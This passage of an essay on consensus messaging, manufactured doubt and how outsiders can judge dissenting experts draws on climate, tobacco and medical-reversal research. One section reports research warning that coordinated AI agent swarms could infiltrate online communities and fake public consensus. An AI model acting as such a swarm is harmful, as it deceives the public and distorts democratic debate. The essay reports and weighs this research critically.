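Leaving out the number can also cause problems. When Teresa Myers and colleagues told people that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed, those people's estimates of the agreement were no higher than the control group's. Landrum and two colleagues asked people what share of scientists must agree for there to be a consensus, and the answers averaged 62%. Someone who hears only that a consensus exists may therefore imagine that more than a third of scientists disagree. Landrum and Slater reply that it is unfair to test a message without numbers by asking for a number. When Toby Bolsen and James Druckman described a report by 300 experts and asked whether most scientists agree, their message had an effect.

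A percentage also doesn't show whether the scientists are competent or reached their views independently, though people apparently infer some of this themselves. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans to imagine surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. For each extra point of agreement, participants' own belief rose by 0.24 points on average on a 100-point scale, so going from 65% to 97% would add about eight points. They also rated the scientists in the majority as more skilled, much as people in Pfänder and colleagues' experiments inferred competence from agreement.

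These changed opinions of scientists accounted for about 45% of the effect on belief in this sample, but for 40% and 9% in two others, so their share of the effect is uncertain. The finding still suggests a way to improve the messages. Another group first read a paragraph about the long history of climate science, and their belief in human-caused climate change was about 2.4 points higher on average at the same levels of agreement.

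However, participants rated the majority as more biased when agreement was higher. Near-unanimity can come from skill or from collusion, and someone who already distrusts climate scientists may see their agreement as a sign that they are protecting one another.

### The fear of backfire

Some researchers think consensus messages make sceptics more sceptical. In 2016, John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a consensus message made Americans who strongly supported free markets less inclined to blame humans for climate change. Other studies have found that Republicans and climate sceptics respond with reactance, meaning that they get angry at the attempt to persuade them and think of counterarguments.

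Van der Linden and colleagues point out that Cook and Lewandowsky, working with Ullrich Ecker, did not replicate the backfire effect in a larger American sample. The best test is *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022), which combined 20 American samples totalling 19,200 participants. The average effect on climate attitudes was 0.11 standard deviations for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. With so few samples, the analysis could have missed a real difference between the groups. But a backfire would require a negative effect on conservatives, and the plausible range for that effect ran from almost exactly zero to 0.13. Other kinds of climate message had an effect of about 0.08 on conservatives, so consensus messages aren't unusually ineffective with them.

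Reactance and a small positive effect can coexist, because a person may resent a message and still believe some of it. In the 27-country experiment, the messages were more effective for people on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists, partly because these groups had started with less accurate estimates of how many scientists agree.

Some people's beliefs can move in the opposite direction from the average. When the stated agreement rose from 97% to 99% in Orchinik and colleagues' experiment, 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change. Nearly half would have done so by chance even if the extra two points had made no difference to anyone, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Still, some participants may have found 99% suspiciously high.

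### Ten strangers under a blog post

Claims about what ordinary people think seem to have less influence. In *Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 393 Americans read a blog post that either explained mainstream climate science or rejected it, followed by ten comments from invented readers who all took the same side. Participants guessed that about 64 of every 100 readers supported the post when the comments agreed with it, and 48 when the comments disagreed.

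Ten strangers therefore changed participants' impression of the whole readership by 16 points. They had much less effect on participants' own acceptance of climate science, measured on a five-point scale. After the mainstream post, acceptance averaged 3.41 with comments defending the science and 3.40 with comments attacking it. After the post that rejected climate science, the averages were 3.19 and 2.99. Across both posts, the comments had no statistically clear effect on acceptance, except among the 183 participants who spent a plausible amount of time reading them. The post itself had a clear effect.

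Lewandowsky and colleagues nevertheless argue that comments influence belief indirectly, by changing how much support people think a view has. They calculate from a statistical model of this indirect effect that hostile comments under a mainstream post lower acceptance by 0.13 points, but the averages in that part of the experiment differed by only 0.01. Kahan's point about correlations also applies here, because people who accept climate science may assume that other readers do too.

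Participants' acceptance of climate science correlated at 0.59 with their estimate of agreement among scientists and at 0.25 with their estimate of agreement among blog readers. This may be because people give experts more weight, but they may also adjust their idea of what scientists think to suit their own opinions. Giving blog readers less weight would be sensible, since few of them have separate evidence about the climate. It would also fit Oktar and Lombrozo's finding that people rarely change their minds when they learn how much of the public disagrees with them.

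### Manufacturing doubt

If people judge a claim partly by whether experts agree, a company that dislikes the claim can attack the appearance of agreement instead of the evidence. American tobacco companies did this for decades. In January 1954, after several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. In it, they claimed that the authorities did not agree on what caused the disease. In 1969, someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson put the strategy in writing: "Doubt is our product." In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a small group of scientists later helped spread doubt about climate change in the same way.

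Some of the early doubt that smoking causes cancer was sincere. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the industry, argued that the same genes might make people both smoke and get cancer. The companies' documents are good evidence of their aims, but not of how many smokers would have quit without the campaign.

Campaigners against climate science have used lists of supposed experts. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker describe the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which had 105 signatories. Many worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it. The organisers of the better-known Oregon petition claim the signatures of 31,487 American scientists, including 9,029 with PhDs. The petition was open to people with degrees in subjects such as medicine and engineering, and many millions of people in the United States have such degrees. Even if every signature is genuine, the signatories are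 well under 1% of those who could have signed.

The petition's effect on readers is easier to measure than the tobacco campaign's. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two earlier experiments that had used the petition. In one, 207 Americans saw the message about the 97%, and a week later half of them saw the petition. Those who saw it then estimated scientists' agreement at 83% on average, compared with 90% for the rest. In the other, 755 people saw either the petition or a word puzzle, with no message about the 97%. The average estimate was 63% among those who saw the petition and 72% among those who saw the puzzle.

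In the larger experiment, the petition also slightly reduced belief, worry and support for action. Support was 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale, a larger effect than the 0.08-point increase from the 97% message in the American experiment with 6,301 people, although the samples differed. The gateway model only partly fitted these results. People who lowered their estimates also tended to lower their support for action, but lower estimates were not clearly linked to changes in belief or worry. When Logemann and colleagues pooled the two experiments with a third study, six of the model's nine links between estimates, beliefs, worry and support were statistically clear.

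People can also create doubt without saying anything false. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that people supported environmental policy less when they read that 80% of scientists agreed than when they read that 98% did. Derek Koehler found that drawing attention to a few dissenters weakened people's impression of a consensus even when they could see how many experts were on each side. A journalist who interviews one scientist from each side may therefore mislead readers unintentionally.

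Bloggers can make doubt look widespread, even if they are all sincere, when they rely on the same source. In a study that Connor Desai and colleagues cite, most of the climate-denial blogs relied on Polar Bear Science, so someone who reads ten blogs that did so has only one source on polar bears.

### Manufacturing a crowd

Faking public agreement requires only accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. One person can run several false identities, called sock puppets, and software can run thousands. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite research on the 2016 American presidential election which found that automated accounts produced at least four times as much Twitter traffic for Donald Trump as for Hillary Clinton. This finding doesn't show whether anyone believed the posts.

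Faking some signs of popularity may have little effect. In one of the experiments in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (2024), the numbers of likes, retweets and comments on false headlines made no difference to participants' estimates of how many people would find the headlines reliable. The estimates did depend on what the comments said, averaging 55 when comments endorsed the headlines and 45 when they discredited them. When participants were instead told what earlier participants had supposedly thought, the averages were 61 and 32.

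Language models make it easy to produce comments that all look different. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of AI agents could coordinate, join online communities and create a false impression of consensus. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that the outcome isn't settled, partly because the public is becoming more sceptical of unverified content.

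According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of AI swarms are already emerging, including memory, consistent personas and the ability to adapt plans. But there is no proof yet that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous swarms. Under the paper's stricter definition, a flood of AI-written political posts doesn't count as a swarm by itself, and neither do fake accounts that repost an organiser's messages on a schedule.

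The measured effects are smaller than those forecast. Dash and colleagues found that posts reworded by ChatGPT slightly raised people's estimates of how many others accepted a false story, but didn't clearly make them believe it. If AI swarms have the same effect, they may be more likely to make dissenters feel outnumbered and keep quiet than to change their minds. But a swarm that argues with people individually for months could be more persuasive than a few posts in an experiment.

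Fake crowds also make real ones less informative. Suppose ten genuine commenters would all endorse a claim 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Their unanimous endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. Now suppose an operator controls one comment thread in ten and always posts ten endorsements there, and readers can't tell which threads are fake. Unanimous endorsement then multiplies the odds by only about 2.4, and if the operator controls half the threads, by about 1.3. A reader who knows this should give the comments little weight, even when they come from ten people who each looked into the claim.

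## How should an outsider choose between a majority and dissenting experts?

A reader who has learned to distrust fake crowds still has to decide what to believe when most experts say one thing and a few say another. She would do better to start by asking how often dissenters turn out to be right than to rely on the stories she has heard. People remember Barry Marshall, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ulcer bacterium, but forget most of the dissenters who were wrong.

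### When doctors test what they already do

Medical reversals are a partial substitute for a count of every dissenting expert, which nobody has made. A reversal happens when a trial finds that a treatment doctors already use is no better than an older or lesser one. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues searched ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment, 138 (38%) found it better, and the rest were inconclusive.

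Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) concluded from this that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. But the 40% covers only practices that researchers chose to test, in studies that one journal chose to publish. Researchers have more reason to test a practice when somebody doubts it, and they don't run trials on undisputed practices such as stopping severe bleeding during surgery.

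Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. They describe this as 13% of all trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't count as reversals. Of the other 1,644, 24% were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted reversals in cancer journals and found a lower rate.

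| Review | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share of those tests | Share of all tests, including new practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% | 11% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% | 13% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% | 4% |

The reviews covered different journals and kinds of study, so the falling percentages don't show that medicine is improving.

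Some reversals are clear. Guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, but in a trial with about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more harm. Others are less clear. In a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, 17% fewer of the screened women died of breast cancer, but the plausible range ran from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this trial as a reversal because the benefit wasn't statistically significant. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40. Later reviews of the evidence confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

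The reversal rate also doesn't measure how often dissenters are right. A trial can show that a treatment is useless without supporting anyone's alternative to it. And doctors had adopted many of these treatments because of a plausible mechanism or non-randomised studies, so a sceptic needed only to point out that the evidence was weak. Someone who doubts a common but untested treatment has a fair chance of being right, but that tells us little about someone who rejects a well-tested theory such as the germ theory of disease.

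### Claims that nearly every scientist accepts

The majority's record is much better on well-tested claims. Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?* that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

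Scientists have changed their minds. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers mentions the old beliefs that skull shape reveals mental strengths and that continents don't drift. But according to the science educator Glenn Branch, in a 2024 review of Vickers's *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers examined the belief in fixed continents and concluded that it had met neither condition. Geologists had reasons to be unsure. *On the origin of continents*, in Works in Progress, describes how Alfred Wegener could point to fossils of the same species on continents thousands of miles apart. But he also cited measurements that had Greenland moving ten metres a year, about a hundred times too fast.

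The weak point of this argument is diversity, a term Vickers never defines, as Branch notes. Vickers excludes nineteenth-century physics, a possible counterexample, because about 99% of physicists were men. If he can exclude any consensus for lack of diversity after it has failed, a perfect record is less impressive. The number of claims that have had a real chance to fail also matters. If 100 had and none did, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

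Still, a clear counterexample would be hard to find, and outsiders can use the rule without examining the primary evidence, as McAllister's *Peter Vickers on future-proof, facts and public policy* points out. The claim that a coronavirus causes COVID-19 qualifies, but in Vickers's view the claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs doesn't yet. The World Health Organization's denial in 2020 that the virus was airborne would have failed too, since hundreds of scientists soon objected in public.

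An outsider usually can't tell whether agreement has reached 95%, but Vickers's rule of thumb is that serious opposition within the field is easy to find below that level and very hard to find above it. He wants to measure agreement by surveying scientists around the world, though Coda Story reports that a pilot question about the colour of grass set off a debate about whether objects really have colours. He offers the 95% threshold as a way to recognise safe claims, not to rule out the others, so a claim that falls short may still be true.

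### What a favourable sign is worth

Suppose that 2% of dissents are right, and that some favourable sign appears in 80% of right dissents and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 dissents, 20 are right, and 16 of those have the sign. Another 980 are wrong, and 98 of those have it. So 16 of the 114 dissents with the sign are right, or about 14%. An outsider who sees the sign should therefore think the dissenter about seven times as likely to be right as before, but still probably wrong.

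The 2% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Dissents that are right | Right, given one sign | Right, given two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% |
| 24% | 72% | 95% |

The bottom row uses the reversal rate from the three-journal review, and might suit a doctor who doubts a common treatment that has little evidence behind it. The top row might suit a challenge to something that nearly every scientist calls a fact. The last column is optimistic because the signs tend to occur together. A dissenter with a good degree is more likely to have a good job, so the job adds little evidence beyond the degree.

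A 14% chance that a dissenter is right can still be worth acting on. If the dissenter's treatment would save £50 million if it worked, a £1 million trial is worth running, even though it will probably fail. Doctors should not prescribe the treatment in the meantime unless it is very safe.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists the evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

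Novices usually can't check the technical steps of an argument, but Goldman suggests they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. He warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which a well-coached witness can learn. Unanswered objections can also mislead. Most experts don't reply to every crank, so a dissenter's objection may have gone unanswered only because nobody thought it worth the time.

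Other experts' agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that they would have noticed a mistake. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He sees degrees and other credentials as a form of agreement too, because a university awards them to people who have mastered the methods and accept the basic facts that its staff consider fundamental. Credentials can therefore help an outsider dismiss an impostor, but they help much less in a dispute between two professors, and not at all if the whole field is mistaken about its foundations. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less expertise.

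Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman describes a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits were unfavourable, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose the non-profit reports were always right and the companies' drugs were no better than the others. Then 38% of the companies' drugs deserved an unfavourable report but only 5% got one, so about 87% of the bad drugs got a favourable report. A favourable company-funded report would then multiply the odds that a drug was good by only about 1.15. The real multiplier is probably higher, since companies may fund studies of their more promising drugs.

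Money also affects which questions researchers ask, because a company has little reason to find out that its product doesn't work. Industry was the sole funder of only 9% of the studies behind the 396 medical reversals, although it funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials over much of the period.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for choosing between experts. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but anyone standing outside on the right day can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. If she keeps getting eclipses right, she must know something about them. Many disputes, however, produce no predictions that a novice can check so easily. Luck can also look like skill. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and outsiders will hear about that person rather than the others.

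The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* turns a similar list into questions for policy makers, including "who has the numbers on their side?" On its own, that question encourages people to count followers. All of these tests also take some knowledge of the field to use well. Someone who doesn't know which credentials matter, or which rebuttals are any good, may pick the expert she already liked.

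### Who agrees, and why

An outsider can ask why most experts agree, rather than compare individual experts. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that researchers may reach a consensus because they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy. He argues that a consensus deserves trust when the best explanation for it is that the researchers know the answer, and gives three conditions that make this likely. The researchers should share standards of evidence and use their terms the same way, so they are agreeing about the same thing. Their evidence should appear to come from several methods. And they should be socially diverse, for example in their politics and in who pays them, which makes a shared interest a less plausible explanation.

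The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts would have failed the condition about evidence. An outsider in 1960 could have found this out by asking what the advice was based on, without knowing anything about infant breathing.

Miller's conditions are harder to meet together than separately. Scientists usually learn shared standards through shared training, which can also give people of different sexes, nationalities and politics the same blind spot. The number of experts matters too. The blog Vridar (2025) quotes a rule that hundreds of experts in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough. If only a handful of people understand a topic, they may well be right, but an outsider can't infer that from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning.

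In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Naomi Oreskes argues that science is reliable because scientists criticise one another, and that they do this better when they have different experiences and assumptions. One of her examples is the American doctor Edward Clarke, who claimed in 1873 that higher education would damage women's fertility because the body had a limited supply of energy. The physician Mary Putnam Jacobi answered him with data, but few women held positions from which they could do so. Diversity in a profession helps only if critics can speak without being punished and others have to answer them.

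Whether experts should also be independent of each other is harder to settle than it looks. Finnur Dellsén offered a proof in 2020 that agreement is more reliable when experts decide more independently. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but objects to the assumption that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Experts who influence each other agree more often overall. If they don't agree more often on truths, they must agree more often on falsehoods, so the assumption already implies that their agreement is less reliable.

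Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

| Pair of experts | Both accept a true claim | Both accept a false claim | Chance the claim is true if both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| Influence makes them agree more on falsehoods | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| Influence makes them agree more on truths | 65% | 9% | 88% |

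All six experts are equally accurate individually, and both pairs who influence each other agree equally often. The bottom row could describe two people who can each rule out half of the alternatives and who explain their reasons to each other. The middle row could describe a junior doctor who accepts whatever her boss accepts.

Wright proposes a different reason to value independence, which he calls critical triangulation. A group is less likely to accept a false claim if its members examine it from more points of view. An expert who defers to a colleague wastes whatever she knows that he doesn't. But ten experts with identical training add little even if each thinks for herself, since they are in effect checking the same evidence ten times. To judge a policy's effect on unemployment, Wright would rather have a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist than three macroeconomists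 from the US Federal Reserve. This is an argument about how groups reason rather than a proof, and he accepts that other effects may sometimes outweigh it. But it fits the experiments in which discussion helped people solve puzzles. It also gives an outsider a reason to check whether experts who agree have discussed the evidence, since they can still be worth trusting if they have but may not be if they merely signed the same statement.

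### Should people defer by default?

All these tests take time, and people tend to overrate their own judgement when they apply them, so some writers think it is better to defer. In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, the programmer Hal Finney proposed following the average opinion of humanity on most issues unless there are very strong reasons not to.

His main argument uses a bell curve. Suppose people guess the length of a bridge, their guesses average 100 metres with a standard deviation of 20, and the true length is 110. Only the people who guessed between 100 and 120 metres, about 34% of them, are closer to the truth than the average is. Everyone else would do better to adopt the average. The share who beat the average is always less than half, however wrong the average is.

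That is true of a bell curve, but not of yes-or-no questions. If 60% of people give the wrong answer and everyone defers to the majority, the 40% who were right become wrong too. Deference then helps only if majorities are right often enough, which is the assumption Condorcet's theorem depends on. Finney's argument also concerns a person who has no idea where on the curve she is. An engineer who has measured the bridge has some idea, although Finney would reply that most people think they are better informed than average.

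The doctor and researcher Gregory Lewis defends a stricter position, usually called epistemic modesty, but wants people to defer to experts rather than to humanity at large. He argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally competent. If two equally good botanists have examined the same tree, and one is 80% sure it is an oak while the other is 40% sure, both should move to about 60%, because neither has any reason to think the other is the one who is mistaken.

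Averaging works here because the botanists have the same evidence. If a diagnosis is 50% likely beforehand, and two doctors each become 80% sure of it because of separate tests, they should be about 94% sure once they combine their results. Lewis accepts that simple averaging isn't exactly right, but anyone who wants to improve on it has to ask where the experts' opinions came from, which means assessing at least some of the evidence herself.

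Lewis is more persuasive about people who dismiss experts as biased. Ideology may distort what economists believe, he argues, but amateurs have ideologies too and know less economics. If a dissenter has new evidence, Lewis suggests showing it to the experts and seeing whether they change their minds. That is a good test when the experts look at the evidence. It would have been unfair to John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, because the authorities refused his proposal for a trial.

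One worry is that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. Lewis suggests keeping two opinions, one based on your own reading of the evidence and another that also takes other people's opinions into account. Researchers can pursue the first while admitting that it is probably wrong, and should report it so that others don't count the same opinion twice. The doctors in the information cascade would have avoided their mistake by reporting the first kind of opinion.

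Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when to expect society to get things right. Anyone who spots an underpriced share can make money by buying it, so an amateur will rarely find one. But an amateur who spots a central bank's mistake can't make the bank correct it, and the officials who could may gain nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, which he and several economics bloggers thought was creating too little money. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, particularly admired the book's account of how bureaucracies fail.

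One commenter on the chapter *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* summarised its advice as considering the incentives case by case, without general rules about how far to trust experts, and found this fairly obvious. Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) makes the stronger point that if the average voter could see how to fix the institutions it discusses, somebody would probably have fixed them. People who say they can see how should therefore have evidence that they are above average.

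I think that is right, and it limits what Yudkowsky's argument can show. Bad incentives explain some of professions' mistakes. For example, it was nobody's job to combine the studies of infant sleep. But knowing that an institution could easily be wrong isn't enough to identify which of its critics is right. It might justify starting from the bottom row of the table of dissents instead of the middle one, but even there a dissenter is probably wrong unless other evidence supports them.

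Lewis acknowledges that his position also has a gap. In the early 1940s, someone who wanted to know whether a vastly more powerful bomb was possible could have asked experts on explosives, who would probably have said no, or nuclear physicists, who would have said yes. To defer to the right experts, they had to know that the question was about physics.

### An ulcer patient in 1985

Suppose that at the start of 1985, a woman with recurring ulcers reads about Barry Marshall's claim that a bacterium causes them. Most stomach specialists think he is wrong, and they have better credentials than he does.

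Comparing the two sides' interests doesn't help an outsider much in judging the dissenter who says bacteria cause ulcers. The companies that sell acid-reducing drugs would lose money if he were right, but he would become famous. The arguments don't clearly favour him either, because he can't yet show that the bacteria come before the ulcers.

The best sign in his favour is that other laboratories looked for the bacterium in their own patients and found it, when they could easily have failed to. Microbiologists also take him seriously, so the agreement against him doesn't extend across the relevant fields and fails Vickers's test. The evidence for the acid theory is that reducing acid heals ulcers, which could be true even if bacteria cause them.

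She can't conclude that Marshall is right, but she has good reason to want a proper trial. In the meantime she should keep taking the acid drugs, which heal most ulcers for a while. By the end of 1988, Marshall's trial has found that ulcers heal more often in patients who are free of the bacterium. This is only one trial, but someone whose ulcers keep returning could now reasonably ask her doctor about antibiotics, more than five years before an official panel recommended them.

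The same tests would have worked badly for Lykoudis, who was largely right. He had no useful records and no other laboratory to back him up, so a sensible outsider would have doubted him.

These tests need to be checked against dissenters who were wrong as well as those who were vindicated. Peter Duesberg, who argued from 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, is one they should screen out. He was a professor at Berkeley, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and an authority on the family of viruses that includes HIV. His credentials were far stronger than Marshall's, but other people's results didn't support him. The evidence against him became overwhelming in the mid-1990s, when combinations of drugs that attack the virus sharply reduced deaths.

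South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, nevertheless took Duesberg and his allies seriously, and his government delayed providing those drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.
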